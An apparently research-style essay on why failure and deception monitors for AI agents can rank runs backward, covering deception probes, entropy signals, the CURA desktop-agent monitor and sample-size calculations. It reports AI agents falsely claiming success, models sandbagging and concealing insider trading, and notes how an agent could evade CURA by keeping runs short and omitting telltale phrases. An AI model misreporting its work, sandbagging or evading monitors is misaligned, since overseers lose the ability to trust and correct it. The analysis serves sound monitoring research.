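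This reversal is uncertain. The figures give more weight to questions with many pairs of right and wrong responses. When Zhou and colleagues weighted all questions equally, Gemma 4-26B scored 0.482, close to guessing, and Gemma 4-E4B scored 0.666. The evidence for a difference between the models is therefore stronger than the evidence for a reversal. The difference may also come partly from the questions, because each model is scored only on those it sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong, and these differ between models.

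Mixing easy and hard tasks also doesn't explain the differences that Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues found between base and tuned models, because they calculated each correlation from a single attempt. But these correlations do not compare successful and failed runs. The researchers also report that entropy separates right from wrong attempts early on, but they sampled one attempt per question, so that result compares different questions.

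Several other reversals haven't been checked for this mixing. Li and colleagues found that the sign of the correlation changed between models on FEVER, but their correlations pooled states from many questions. They call the sign change a case of Simpson's paradox and attribute it to their two sources of uncertainty rather than to a mix of easy and hard questions. We can't tell which explanation is right without results for each question. The sign changes between models on physics questions and programming problems also came from comparisons across questions.

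A predictor can do well on new questions by learning what hard questions have in common, so testing it on new questions does not show that it can tell right from wrong attempts at the same question. *Geometric Signatures of Reasoning* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.88 on questions kept out of training, using only the first fifth of each response. But the study had only three responses per question, and for most questions all three were right or all three were wrong, so it could not establish how much of the signal came from the attempt rather than the question's difficulty.

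### What a convincing test would require

To test a reversal convincingly, researchers would need to run the same model on each task many times and compare its successful and failed attempts at that task. To show that the sign changes with the model, they would also need to compare the models on tasks that each sometimes solves and sometimes fails, weighting those tasks the same way for both models.

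Such a test needs about 115 tasks, each with five successes and five failures, to have an 80 percent chance of distinguishing an AUROC of 0.45 from guessing, according to the formulas that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues use. In their collections with ten attempts per task, only 35 to 41 percent of tasks had both outcomes. A researcher would therefore need roughly 300 tasks and 3,000 runs for each model, and more if the outcomes were less evenly split. Small samples can mislead. In the first 2,000 CoderForge-Preview runs analyzed, a long stretch of thinking at the start fitted the expected direction in 59.5 percent of same-problem pairs, but this fell to 51.0 percent in the larger sample.

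The statistic must also be available during the run. Automata's AUROC was 0.630 using the first quarter of each run, but 0.566 using a fixed number of turns that covered about as much of the run. Much of the difference came from the run's final length, which determines where the first quarter ends.

Scoring can also create a false reversal. Bulut points out that scoring each attempt by the failure rate of the task's other attempts is misleading within a task. If six of ten attempts fail, a failed attempt scores 5/9 and a successful one scores 6/9. Every success then gets a higher failure score than every failure, so the AUROC is 0, even though the score contains no information about the run.

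Researchers can also test this by changing the behavior deliberately. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) ran some models at different levels of reasoning effort on the same benchmarks and found that higher effort lowered accuracy in most cases. Differences in task difficulty can't explain this, because the tasks were the same at each level. But this comparison measures the effect of asking for more reasoning, and a model at a fixed setting may reason for longer than usual for other reasons.

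## What a reversed direction does to a safety monitor

Safety monitors usually have a limit on false alarms, because every alarm takes up a reviewer's time or interrupts a run. Suppose the limit is 5 percent of good runs, whose scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The scores of failures have the same spread around a higher mean, d. The chance that a random failure outscores a random good run is then

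AUROC = Φ(d / √2),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. An AUROC of 0.84 corresponds to d = 1.406. Five percent of good runs score above 1.645, so with the threshold there the monitor catches

Φ(1.406 − 1.645) = Φ(−0.239) ≈ 41 percent

of failures. Reversing the scores moves the failures' mean to −1.406, and the monitor now catches

Φ(−1.406 − 1.645) = Φ(−3.051) ≈ 0.1 percent.

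Reviewing 5 percent of runs at random would catch 5 percent of failures. The table shows the same calculation for a weaker and a stronger signal.

| AUROC in the right direction | Failures caught | Failures caught when reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 18% | 0.9% |
| 0.84 | 41% | 0.1% |
| 0.95 | 75% | 0.004% |

If the direction is wrong, even a weak signal makes the monitor much worse than random review. The fault is hard to detect from the number of alarms. Among 10,000 good runs and 100 failures, the monitor with an AUROC of 0.84 raises about 541 alarms when the direction is right and 500 when it is wrong.

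The exact figures depend on the shape of the distributions. If failures' scores were twice as spread out as those of good runs, with the same AUROC, the reversed monitor would catch 2.7 percent of failures. Even when real monitors point the right way, they can catch less than the normal curve predicts. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deceptive behavior in agents that use tools, a classifier for falsification had an AUROC of 0.979. With false alarms limited to 2 percent, it caught 57 percent of the deceptive runs, compared with a predicted 79 percent. With a 1 percent limit, it caught 19 percent, compared with a predicted 71 percent. The comparison is rough because the study counted false alarms per turn and detections per run. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) reports a similar gap for a monitor with an AUROC of 0.957, which caught 64 percent at a threshold certified for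 5 percent false alarms.

### Deception probes on new data

The classifier in *AgentDecept* is a linear probe. It multiplies each of a model's internal activations by a learned weight and adds up the results, so the weights define a direction in the space of activations. Researchers hope such probes can detect a lie even when the text looks innocent.

In 2025, the AI safety organization Apollo Research reported AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 for probes on Llama-3.3-70B. *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the training method. The model reads the same factual statement twice, once after an instruction to pretend to be honest and once after an instruction to pretend to be deceptive, and the probe learns to tell the two apart. The method leaves out the last five tokens of the statement so that the probe learns to detect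 the intention rather than whether the statement is true.

An August 2026 replication tested related probes on five smaller models, with 1 to 9 billion parameters, using three of Apollo's datasets. In one dataset the model plays a role that gives it a reason to lie, in another it conceals insider trading, and in the third it deliberately underperforms (sandbagging). Each probe was trained on one dataset and tested on the other two. On new examples from the training dataset, the average AUROC for each model was between 0.88 and 0.91. The average across the 30 tests on other datasets was 0.468.

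That average suggests guessing, but it conceals a consistent reversal. Probes trained on roleplay had these AUROCs on sandbagging:

| Model | AUROC | With scores flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.157 | 0.843 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.186 | 0.814 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.205 | 0.795 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.221 | 0.779 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.273 | 0.727 |

The other 25 tests averaged about 0.52. If scores were normally distributed with equal spread, the Llama-3.1-8B probe would catch about 0.1 percent of sandbagged answers at a 5 percent false-alarm rate. Flipping its direction would raise that to 41 percent, but nobody could have known to flip it without labeled examples of sandbagging. Flipping every probe would not have helped either, since only 11 of the 30 values were below 0.5.

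Sampling error can't explain values this low, because their standard errors were at most 0.016. But the roleplay data are free-form dialogue and the sandbagging data are multiple-choice answers, so a probe could have learned features of style that happen to go with honesty in one dataset and deception in the other. The 70B model also wrote all the responses, and the small models only read them, so the probes measured how a model represents another model's lie. None of this contradicts Apollo's results for the 70B model.

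A second study makes the reversal look less dependable. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, also trained a probe on Apollo's roleplay data with Llama-3.1-8B and tested it on sandbagging. Its AUROC was 0.606, compared with 0.157 in the replication. They read activations near the middle of the network instead of about a quarter of the way through, and used GPT-4o's labels after discarding ambiguous responses. Either difference could have reversed the result, and an engineer choosing a layer would have had no obvious reason to expect the choice to have that effect.

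An AUROC far from 0.5 may also mean less than it seems. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) tested random directions in a model's activations on a different classification problem, and 95% of them had AUROCs spread between 0.09 and 0.91. When two groups of examples differ in several obvious ways, almost any direction separates them somewhat, and chance determines whether it does so forward or backward. All five small models reversed in the same way, but if each model's result were a coin flip, all five would agree one time in 16. Their agreement is even weaker evidence than that suggests, because the models were given the same text, so their results aren't independent.

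### How a probe comes to rank lies below the truth

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) demonstrates one cause of reversal in a controlled setting. While a model answers honestly, the true answer and the answer it is about to give are the same, so a probe trained only on honest answers can learn either one. When the model lies on a yes-or-no question, the two are opposites, and a probe that has learned the upcoming answer ranks every case backward.

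Probes trained only on honest contexts scored near zero at the model's final layer when the model was deceptive. Probes trained on both honest and deceptive contexts had an AUROC of 1.000 at the same layer, including on a model that had learned to lie because training rewarded it, so the layer still contained information about the truth. The first probes had learned to track what the model said instead of what was true, because the two had always agreed in their training data.

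The definition of a lie can also produce a reversal. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) worked with Llama-3.3-70B and built a dataset in which the user asks the model to pretend to be dishonest. They labeled true statements in this dataset as lies because the user expects false ones. A probe trained on it had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary true and false statements. A probe that had only learned to recognize truth would also score below chance, because true statements were labeled as lies in its training data.

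Ying and colleagues found that they could account for nearly all the differences in transfer with a measure of similarity between two probes,

(w_A · Σw_B) / √((w_A · Σw_A)(w_B · Σw_B)),

where w_A and w_B are the probes' weights and Σ is the covariance of the activations in the test data. This is the correlation between the two probes' scores on that data. If probe B comes from the test dataset and ranks it correctly, a negative correlation means that probe A tends to rank it backward. The measure explained 98 percent of the variation in AUROC. It can't replace labels, though, because training probe B requires them.

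Prompt length can have a similar effect. In *Rift* (2026), a deception probe trained on a Qwen model scored 0.96 on Phi-3, a model from another family. When the study matched the lengths of honest and deceptive prompts, the score dropped to near 0.

### Varied training or a probe for each kind of lie

One reply is that these probes fail because their training data are too narrow. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, tested probes on Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Their AUROCs were at least 0.998 on clean data but collapsed when the text's style changed. After training on several styles, the probes averaged 0.979 to 0.983 on styles outside the training data. To check whether the probes were only measuring entropy, Kumar removed its influence, which changed the AUROC by at most 0.004.

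This is good evidence that training on varied styles can fix failures caused by style, but it doesn't show whether a probe can recognize a new kind of lie. Ying and colleagues trained a probe on all their datasets together, and it worked on all of them, but its training data already included examples of every kind of lie.

Tests on unseen kinds of lies have been less encouraging. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) had models produce their own lies in 12 settings, then trained them to answer whether they had lied. The AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lies in the training data but only reached 0.70 to 0.75 on others. Borrowed text was not the problem, since the models had produced the lies themselves. Combining more datasets did not help, and detectors trained on other lies almost never recognized sandbagging. A detector trained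 on one kind of sandbagging did transfer to another in which the model also claimed to be incapable, which suggests that it had learned what such claims look like.

*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) found a similar drop with probes on larger models, from 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on to 0.67 on new kinds. The gap grew as the probes got more access to the models' internals. Probes that used eight numbers describing the output probabilities transferred comparatively well, perhaps because they had less opportunity to learn details of one dataset. In both studies the average score on new kinds of lies was above 0.5, so weak transfer is better established than reversal.

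Natarajan and colleagues instead match the probe to the kind of deception. They trained probes on Gemma-2-9B with different pairs of instructions, such as pairs about concealment or lying under pressure, and tested them on ten datasets of the model's own responses. On a dataset in which the model knows a fact but is under pressure to misstate it, the standard probe had an AUROC of 0.374. Reversing that probe's scores would give 0.626, while a probe trained on instructions about pressure reached 0.697. On sandbagging, a probe for concealment raised the AUROC from 0.518 to 0.657.

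The matched probes have an advantage in this comparison because the researchers tried every probe on each dataset and reported the best. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, a later version of the study, acknowledges this and reports an average gain of 0.108 with the best probe for each dataset but only 0.032 with the best single probe. Its experiments on synthetic data suggest that a designer who knows which kind of deception to expect can achieve the larger gain.

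A developer worried about one particular kind of deception can follow that advice, but one who doesn't know what to expect would be choosing a direction blindly. *Telling FIBS* (2026) argues instead for richer training data and more flexible probes, since a model may represent deception along many directions at once. Yoo and Skapars offer some support for this. They found that a probe using only 8 to 15 well-chosen patterns in the activations transferred nearly as well as one trained on the target, but they needed labels from the target to find those patterns. When a language model chose patterns from descriptions alone, the AUROC rose from 0.706 to 0.881 on concealed insider trading, but only from 0.606 to 0.662 on sandbagging.

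### A looping agent and a misreporting one

Behavioral monitors don't need access to activations, but their signals also depend on the agent. *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026; not the Kumar who wrote the probe study) monitored agents that operate a desktop computer and compared two of them on the same 361 tasks. A system built on qwen3.7-plus solved 290, and UI-TARS-1.5-7B solved 113.

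The stronger agent claimed success at the end of 64 of its 71 failures and never declared failure. The weaker one declared failure 142 times, though more than half of its claims of success were false. A monitor relying on the agents' own reports would therefore have been especially bad at spotting the stronger agent's failures.

The weaker agent tended to fail by looping, so its failures could be predicted from how often it returned to a screen (AUROC 0.765) or repeated an action (0.746). Repetition was a much less useful predictor for the stronger agent, whose failures looked orderly but took more work. The best single predictor of its failures was the number of tokens it produced (0.80).

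This is a change in which signals are informative, not a sign reversal, and the change is only partial. Kumar and colleagues also report an AUROC of 0.818 for token count on the weaker agent, higher than for any repetition measure, so long output was a warning sign for both agents. Other signals did not carry over. Adding a measure of unexpected screen changes improved a combined predictor for the stronger agent from 0.803 to 0.828, but the combined predictor for the weaker agent, at 0.768, did worse than output length alone.

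Some of this accuracy probably comes from recognizing hard tasks, since each agent attempted each task once. For the stronger agent, a predictor had an AUROC of 0.69 before the agent took any action.

### What a false-alarm guarantee covers

CURA, the monitor that Kumar and colleagues built, combines six signals at each step. These include tokens, phrases such as "not working" in the agent's reasoning, and how unusual the step is compared with steps in successful runs. It puts each signal on a common scale, gives it a sign chosen in advance, and adds them to get a step score S_t. It then keeps a running total,

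W_t = max(0, W_{t−1} + S_t − 0.5),

and sounds an alarm when W_t reaches a threshold. Step scores of 0.2, 1.5, 2.0 and −1.0 would give totals of 0, 1.0, 2.5 and 1.0. One odd step therefore has little effect, while a long series of them raises an alarm.

Setting the threshold requires only successful runs. The designers use some of them to learn what normal steps look like, then test thresholds on the rest. They start with the highest threshold and work down, stopping when they can no longer be 95 percent confident that the false-alarm rate is within the limit. With 100 test runs and a 10 percent limit, for example, a threshold passes if it produces at most four false alarms. Five is too many because a true rate of 10 percent would produce five or fewer more than 5 percent of the time.

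With the limit at 10 percent, CURA caught 42 percent of failures, typically 31 steps before the run ended, and raised false alarms on 6.6 percent of successes. In repeated tests with successes held out from calibration, it caught 41 percent of failures, compared with 34 percent for an alarm based on tokens or on the number of steps. At a 5 percent limit, the token alarm did slightly better than CURA.

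The guarantee covers only false alarms, as Kumar and colleagues stress. If the designers reversed all six signs and set a new threshold on the same successful runs, they would get the same guarantee for a monitor that caught almost no failures. Successful runs can be used to estimate how often a monitor will interrupt good work, but not whether it will detect failures.

One of CURA's signals shows how choosing a signal's direction in advance might go wrong. The monitor appears to treat high entropy over the screens an agent has visited as a warning. This entropy is at most 1 bit for an agent that alternates between two screens, and 3 bits for one that spends equal time on eight. Tight loops would therefore lower this part of the score, although another signal, the lack of new screens, would raise the overall score. The entropy signal had an AUROC of 0.69 on the stronger agent. Kumar and colleagues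 give no figure for the weaker agent, which looped far more.

The guarantee also stops holding when the agent changes. Replacing the planning model with a stronger one tripled the false-alarm rate and lowered the AUROC to 0.717. The signs were still correct, but the threshold had to be recalibrated on new successful runs.

CURA catches long struggles better than quick mistakes. It detected 17 of 28 failures on tasks involving several applications, two of nine in the browser, and none of five in the media player and word processor. Many of the missed runs ended quickly with a confident claim of success. In one document-editing task, the agent behaved normally and carried out its plan correctly, but the plan rested on wrong assumptions about style and would have scored 0.29 out of 1. An agent trying to avoid detection could also keep its runs short and leave out the telltale phrases, so Kumar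 and colleagues don't claim that CURA protects against deliberate evasion.

### Monitors built from agent traces

Another type of monitor learns the usual order of actions from a log of past runs. Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, give each kind of action its own state and count how often one follows another. (This is a different Cho from the one who studied confidence on TruthfulQA.) A run's average surprise is

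−(1/T) Σ log₂ P(aₜ | qₜ),

where T is the number of steps, aₜ is the action at step t and qₜ is the state before it. If an agent follows a search with an edit half the time and with another search an eighth of the time, these steps contribute 1 bit and 3 bits.

A classifier trained on such features and others, like error rates and message lengths, predicted failure with AUROCs of up to 0.94. Checking only whether a run fitted the learned pattern gave about 0.50, no better than chance, which makes sense because the logs contained failures as well as successes. An unusual sequence of actions was therefore not enough to predict failure, and the classifier needed labeled outcomes to learn which features pointed to it.

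The direction seems to have transferred fairly well between models. On customer service tasks, classifiers trained on one model's runs averaged 0.786 on another's and 0.877 on the same model's. All four models used the same tools and tasks, so this doesn't show that the direction would hold with different ones. An average over 36 pairs could also include a few reversals.

The simpler live monitor, which flags repetitive runs of a coding agent, has a high F1 score even though it is weak at telling failed runs from successful ones. F1, a common measure that combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures caught, was 0.904. But 84 percent of the runs failed, so flagging every run would have scored 0.914. The reported figures imply that the monitor also flagged about 84 percent of the successful runs. Its AUROC, which doesn't depend on how common failures are, was 0.66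 at the nearest checkpoint.

### Logging entropy without scoring it

Some designers avoid choosing a direction by not turning the statistic into a quality score. Arigbabu (2026), in *Entropy-Based Observability for AI Agent Behavior*, proposes logging several kinds of entropy as telemetry, which is routine data that helps engineers see what a system is doing. Action entropy measures how varied an agent's actions are, tool entropy measures how varied its tool use is, trajectory entropy measures how much whole runs differ, and outcome entropy measures how much the results differ.

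Arigbabu reasons that each value is ambiguous. Low action entropy can mean focus or rigidity, and high action entropy can mean useful exploration or indecision. Combinations are easier to interpret: if trajectory entropy is moderate, outcome entropy is low and most runs succeed, the agent is probably adapting its methods without becoming unreliable. If an agent that has always used one search tool starts using several, an engineer should look at the runs before deciding whether anything is wrong. *Early Diagnosis of Wasted Computation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Failure-Aware Observability* (2026) similarly treats loops and other signals as reasons to look closer, not as rules for stopping automatically.

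Arigbabu's experiments show that the quantities can be computed, but not that they help anyone find failures. The first experiment used 72 synthetic runs whose structure was known in advance. In the second, two versions of an agent that plans a course of study each attempted three tasks. All six runs succeeded, and each had an action entropy of 2.32 bits, the value for five different actions used once each. The values matched because the software recorded both versions in the same five-step format, so the entropy reflected the format more than the agents' behavior.

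Using the score only as telemetry prevents a reversed score from automatically stopping good runs, but once engineers have more logs than they can read, they must decide which changes should trigger an alert. An alert for a sudden rise in tool entropy would miss an agent that has become stuck on one tool, which lowers entropy. Alerts for both rises and falls would catch it, but they would be less sensitive, as with any two-sided test. Logging each run's outcome alongside its entropy would let engineers check later which changes preceded failures.

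## When the direction can be known before deployment

Without a record of which runs succeeded, engineers can log a statistic for any number of runs and still not learn its direction. Suppose half the runs fail on each of two tasks. On the first task, the statistic is normally distributed with mean 0 among successes and mean 1 among failures. On the second, the means are swapped. The standard deviation is 1 in every group, so the two logs have the same distribution of values. A monitor that treats high values as a warning of failure has an AUROC of 0.76 on the first task and 0.24 on the second.

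### Why unlabeled data can't settle the sign

The same limit applies to any rule that assigns alarm scores without using outcomes. Let A be the rule's AUROC on the first task. The second task has the same data, so the rule gives the same scores, but success and failure are swapped. Every pair of runs it ranked correctly on the first task is now ranked incorrectly, so its AUROC is 1 − A. Clustering the runs, measuring their distance from the average or training a neural network on the log may change A, but the average AUROC over the two tasks is always 0.5.

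Knowing the failure rate isn't enough to determine the direction either. Suppose ten runs have the values 1 to 10, and the engineer knows that two of them failed. An alarm on high values has an AUROC of 1 if the failures are the runs at 9 and 10, and 0 if they are the runs at 1 and 2. Gneiting and Vogel prove that the distribution of the statistic, the failure rate and the ROC curve together determine how the statistic and the outcome are related. As the example shows, the first two alone don't determine the direction.

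Calibrated confidence does not escape this limit. The covariance argument fixes its direction without using individual outcomes, but it assumes calibration, which is itself a claim about outcomes. A calibrated model is right on 80 percent of its answers at confidence 0.8 and on 40 percent at 0.4. If right and wrong answers were swapped, it would be right on 20 and 60 percent and would no longer be calibrated. Knowing that a model is calibrated therefore provides information that the unlabeled log does not contain.

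### When a statistic has a single direction

Even an engineer who knows every outcome may find that a statistic has no single direction. Let f_F(x) be the density of the statistic among failures, f_S(x) its density among successes and π the share of runs that fail. The odds that a run with value x is a failure are

P(failure | x) / P(success | x) = (π / (1 − π)) × f_F(x) / f_S(x).

High values are the right warning of failure over the whole scale exactly when the ratio f_F(x) / f_S(x) never falls as x rises, and low values are the right warning when it never rises. In the first task above, the ratio is e^(x − 1/2), which rises everywhere. The ratio does not depend on the failure rate π, so the direction stays the same if failures become ten times rarer, provided that the distributions of x among failures and among successes do not change.

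The condition fails when very low and very high values both go with failure. Suppose successes follow N(0, 1) and failures N(0, 4), which has the same mean but twice the standard deviation. The ratio is then

f_F(x) / f_S(x) = ½ e^(3x²/8).

The likelihood ratio of failure to success is 0.5 at x = 0, about 2.2 at −2 and 2, and about 14.6 at −3 and 3. Very high and very low values are therefore both more likely under failure than success, and by symmetry the AUROC is exactly 0.5 whether the alarm is set on high values or low ones. The statistic is still informative, because an alarm on distance from 0 has an AUROC of 0.70. Even an alarm on high values alone catches 21 percent of failures at a 5 percent false-alarm rate. Its AUROC is only 0.5 because it ranks failures with very low values as the safest runs.

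A milder violation is easier to overlook. Suppose successes have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, while failures have mean 1 and standard deviation 2. An alarm on high values has an AUROC of 0.67, so its direction seems right. But the ratio of failure density to success density falls until x = −1/3 and then rises. At x = −3 the density is about six times as high among failures as among successes, yet the alarm ranks such a run among the safest. Gneiting and Vogel note that normal distributions meet the condition only when both groups have the same spread. Any difference in spread therefore creates a region where the direction is wrong, although that region may be too far out to matter.

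A designer can always meet the condition by using the ratio as the alarm score, as *Proper likelihood ratio based ROC curves for general binary classification problems* (2018) points out. In the example with two dangerous tails, this gives the same ranking as distance from 0. But calculating the ratio requires knowing how failures are distributed, which the designer usually doesn't know.

### What the task's goal implies

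In the pole and car tasks, an engineer who knows everything that can end an episode can tell from the goal whether longer episodes mean success or failure. For subtler statistics, working out the direction from the goal takes more theory. Researchers in human movement science have disagreed about one such case for decades.

In 1992, Lipsitz and Goldberger proposed that aging lowers the complexity of the body's signals. The review *Aging induced loss of complexity and dedifferentiation* describes their evidence that heart rate fluctuations become more regular with age and disease, a change that ordinary measures of variability had missed. Other researchers came to treat the loss of complexity as a general principle of aging. In 2002, Vaillancourt and Newell argued that complexity can fall or rise with age, depending on the demands of the task.

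Both sides often measure complexity by sample entropy, which describes how irregular a signal is over time. It is calculated from pairs of short stretches of the signal that nearly match, using the share that still match one point later. Sample entropy is the negative natural logarithm of that share, so it is 0.22 if 80 percent still match and 0.92 if 40 percent do.

*Performance, complexity and dynamics of force maintenance and modulation* (Knol, Huys and colleagues, 2019) compared 18 young adults with 12 older adults, whose average age was 77. Participants pinched a force sensor between thumb and index finger and tried to keep a line on a screen matched to a target. The target force was constant in one task and followed a sine wave in the other. The researchers averaged sample entropy over 25 time scales.

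The older adults were less accurate than the young adults in both tasks, with a typical error 61 percent larger for the constant target and 122 percent larger for the sine wave. But their entropy was lower with the constant target and higher with the sine wave. A monitor that treated low entropy as a sign of poor control would have correctly flagged the older adults in the first task but wrongly flagged the young adults in the second.

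Morrison and Newell (2012), in *Aging, Neuromuscular Decline, and the Change in Physiological and Behavioral Complexity*, explain this by what each task requires. Holding a constant force well takes many small, independent corrections, which make the signal irregular. Following a sine wave well requires suppressing those irregularities to produce a regular pattern. On this account, older adults are less able to adapt in either direction, so their entropy is too low when they hold a constant force and too high when they follow a sine wave.

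This suggests that the direction can be predicted from whether good performance requires more or less irregularity than the system produces on its own. Task difficulty would be a poor predictor. Morrison and Newell report that older adults had higher entropy than young adults when tracking a sine wave, which is harder than holding a constant force, but lower entropy when holding up a whole arm, which is harder than holding up one finger. The direction also depends on which signal is measured. In people with Parkinson's disease, hand tremor was less complex than in healthy people of similar age, but whole-body sway was more complex.

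Studies that use only constant targets can't settle the dispute, because both sides predict lower entropy for those targets. *Bilateral ankle dorsiflexion force control impairments in older adults* found that older adults' forces were less complex than young adults', and *Complexity of plantar flexor torque and gait covaries in older adults* still describes aging as making torque and walking overly regular. The sine-wave task is the better test, and its result favors Vaillancourt and Newell.

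*Aging and skeletal muscle force control*, a review by Pethick, Taylor and Harridge (2022), supports the same view. It cites entropies of 0.48 for old adults and 0.37 for young adults with a constant force, and 0.16 for old adults and 0.21 for young adults with a sine wave. That order contradicts the claim the figures are meant to illustrate, so the labels "old" and "young" were probably swapped, which a reader could not have detected from the four numbers alone.

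A theory that allows changes in both directions is useful to a monitor's designer only if it predicts the direction in advance. Kirkwood (2002) gave his verdict in the subtitle of *Changing complexity in aging*, "a metric not an hypothesis". Knol and colleagues did predict the reversal, but they based the prediction on earlier results from the same two kinds of task. Predicting the direction for a task nobody had tried would be a stronger test. Their experiment also compares age groups, so it doesn't show whether entropy separates one person's good attempts from their bad ones.

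### Failure mechanisms and calibration

We can also infer the direction from how a system fails. An agent that fails by looping returns to the same screens, so repetition is a warning sign of failure. Similarly, training on correct reasoning gives us reason to expect a language model's answer entropy to fall as it approaches the right answer.

This kind of argument assumes that the known mechanism accounts for most failures. If a share q of failures comes from one mechanism and the rest from another, the monitor's AUROC is

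A = q × A₁ + (1 − q) × A₂,

where A₁ and A₂ are its AUROCs on the two kinds of failure. Suppose an alarm on long runs has an AUROC of 0.9 for agents that loop and 0.2 for agents that quickly finish with a confident wrong answer. If loops make up 70 percent of failures, the overall AUROC is 0.69. If they make up less than 43 percent, it is below 0.5.

Calibration establishes the direction of a model's confidence only if someone has checked it on the same task, which requires labeled answers. Even then, it only relates confidence to whether an answer is right, and Li and colleagues stress that calibrated confidence may still be the wrong guide to where extra computation will help. Suppose a calibrated model answers some questions with confidence 0.8 and others with 0.4. If a retry corrects half of the errors in the first group and a tenth of those in the second, it helps on 10 percent of the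 first group and 6 percent of the second, so retries are more useful where the model is more confident.

### How many labeled runs fix the sign

The most direct evidence is a set of runs with known outcomes, but a small set can give the wrong sign by chance. For an uninformative statistic without ties, the standard error of the AUROC is

√((m + n + 1) / (12mn)),

where m is the number of failures and n the number of successes. The table applies this to a statistic whose true AUROC is 0.65, which is 0.15 above guessing. The last column uses a normal approximation to estimate how often the sample would suggest the wrong direction.

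| Successes | Failures | Standard error | Gap in standard errors | Wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 0.092 | 1.6 | 5% |
| 50 | 50 | 0.058 | 2.6 | 0.5% |
| 500 | 5 | 0.130 | 1.2 | 12% |
| 5,000 | 5 | 0.129 | 1.2 | 12% |
| 500 | 10 | 0.092 | 1.6 | 5% |

The main limit is how few failures there are. With five failures, collecting ten times as many successes barely helps, while five more failures help as much as switching to a balanced sample of 20 failures and 20 successes. Even with unlimited successes, it takes about 15 failures to put an AUROC of 0.65 two standard errors from chance, which means about 1,500 runs if 1 percent of them fail. At that failure rate, an AUROC of 0.55 would take about 133 failures, or 13,300 runs.

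*Rethinking How We Evaluate Methodological Progress in Health AI* (Pollet and McDermott, 2026) uses a more cautious rule for models that predict events from hospital records. It takes the standard error to be at most about 1/(2√N), where N is the size of the smaller group. For one set of tasks, it requires at least 150 cases in that group, which limits the standard error to about 0.04. With five failures, the rule gives 0.22 instead of 0.13.

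The larger figure is realistic when failures occur at both extremes. If every failure lies either above or below all the successes, the measured AUROC is the share of failures at the top. If each end is equally likely and there are five failures, four or five of them will be at the top in 19 percent of samples. The AUROC will then be at least 0.8, even though the statistic has no single direction. Engineers should therefore plot the failures before choosing a sign.

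A few labels are more useful when combined with an argument from the goal or the mechanism. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the true AUROC is 0.65 and a 10 percent chance that it is 0.35. A sample of 500 successes and five failures then gives an AUROC of 0.40. With a standard error of 0.13, that result is about six times as likely if the true value is 0.35 as if it is 0.65. The odds in favor of the original direction fall from 9 to 1 to about 1.5 to 1, or a probability of 60 percent. The engineer should still lean toward the original direction but not rely on it.

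These calculations assume that the labeled runs are independent and representative of the runs the monitor will see. Learning signs from paired runs starts with a coin flip because reviewing only the runs that trigger an alarm would miss failures at the other end of the scale. Deliberately caused failures are easier to collect but may differ from natural ones. The deception probes trained on role-played lies ranked sandbagging backward in five models.

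Checks that take less work also need validation. For world models, Aadithiyan recommended using the sign of one correlation to determine a test's direction, but the sign gave the wrong direction for one of three tasks.

### What makes a known direction invalid

A new model can fail differently on the same task. On one pushing task, jerky motion predicted failure well for one robot policy but had no clear predictive value for another. With a new model, the direction may also stay the same while the old threshold stops working, as happened with CURA, so an engineer needs to check both.

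A direction that worked can stop working when the mix of tasks changes. In the earlier example with an easy task and a hard one, an alarm on long runs worked only because most long runs were attempts at the hard task. If a company began sending all hard tasks to another system, the alarm's AUROC would fall from 0.73 to 0.47. A new mix can also make calibration worse.

New kinds of failure can reverse a monitor's direction even if nobody changes the model or the tasks. Repairs can have the same effect by removing the failures that the monitor was good at catching. Suppose an agent has 100 failures, of which 70 are loops and 30 are quick, confident mistakes, and the alarm on long runs has the AUROCs given above. If engineers fix 57 of the loops, loops make up only 30 percent of the remaining failures, and the overall AUROC drops from 0.69 to 0.41. The agent fails less often, but the alarm now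 tends to rank successful runs above failed ones.

### Monitoring without a known direction

An engineer who is unsure of the direction can flag unusual values on both sides, but this catches fewer failures than a one-sided alarm in the correct direction. The table shows the difference when failures shift a normally distributed statistic without changing its spread and the monitor is allowed to flag 5 percent of good runs. The last column shows how sure of the direction an engineer must be for a one-sided alarm to catch more failures on average than a two-sided one.

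| AUROC in the right direction | Caught by the right one-sided alarm | Caught by a two-sided alarm | Certainty needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 18% | 12% | 61% |
| 0.84 | 41% | 29% | 71% |
| 0.95 | 75% | 64% | 85% |

The stronger the signal, the more certain a developer needs to be of its direction before using a one-sided test. With a strong signal, a two-sided test catches almost as many failures as a one-sided test in the right direction, while a one-sided test in the wrong direction misses nearly all of them. Averages also understate the risk of choosing the wrong direction, because the test will keep missing nearly all failures until someone corrects it. A cautious developer might therefore want more certainty than the table suggests.

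The two-sided test fits the view in *Human Movement Variability and Aging* (Stergiou, Kent and McGrath) that healthy movement has an optimal level of variability. But like anomaly detection, the test works only if failures lie farther from the normal average than successes do, and knowing whether they do still requires outside information.

Another option is to log the statistic without acting on it while reviewers check a random sample of runs. If 10 percent of runs fail, checking 5 percent of 3,000 runs gives 150 labels, including about 15 failures. That is roughly enough to establish the direction of a statistic with an AUROC of 0.65.

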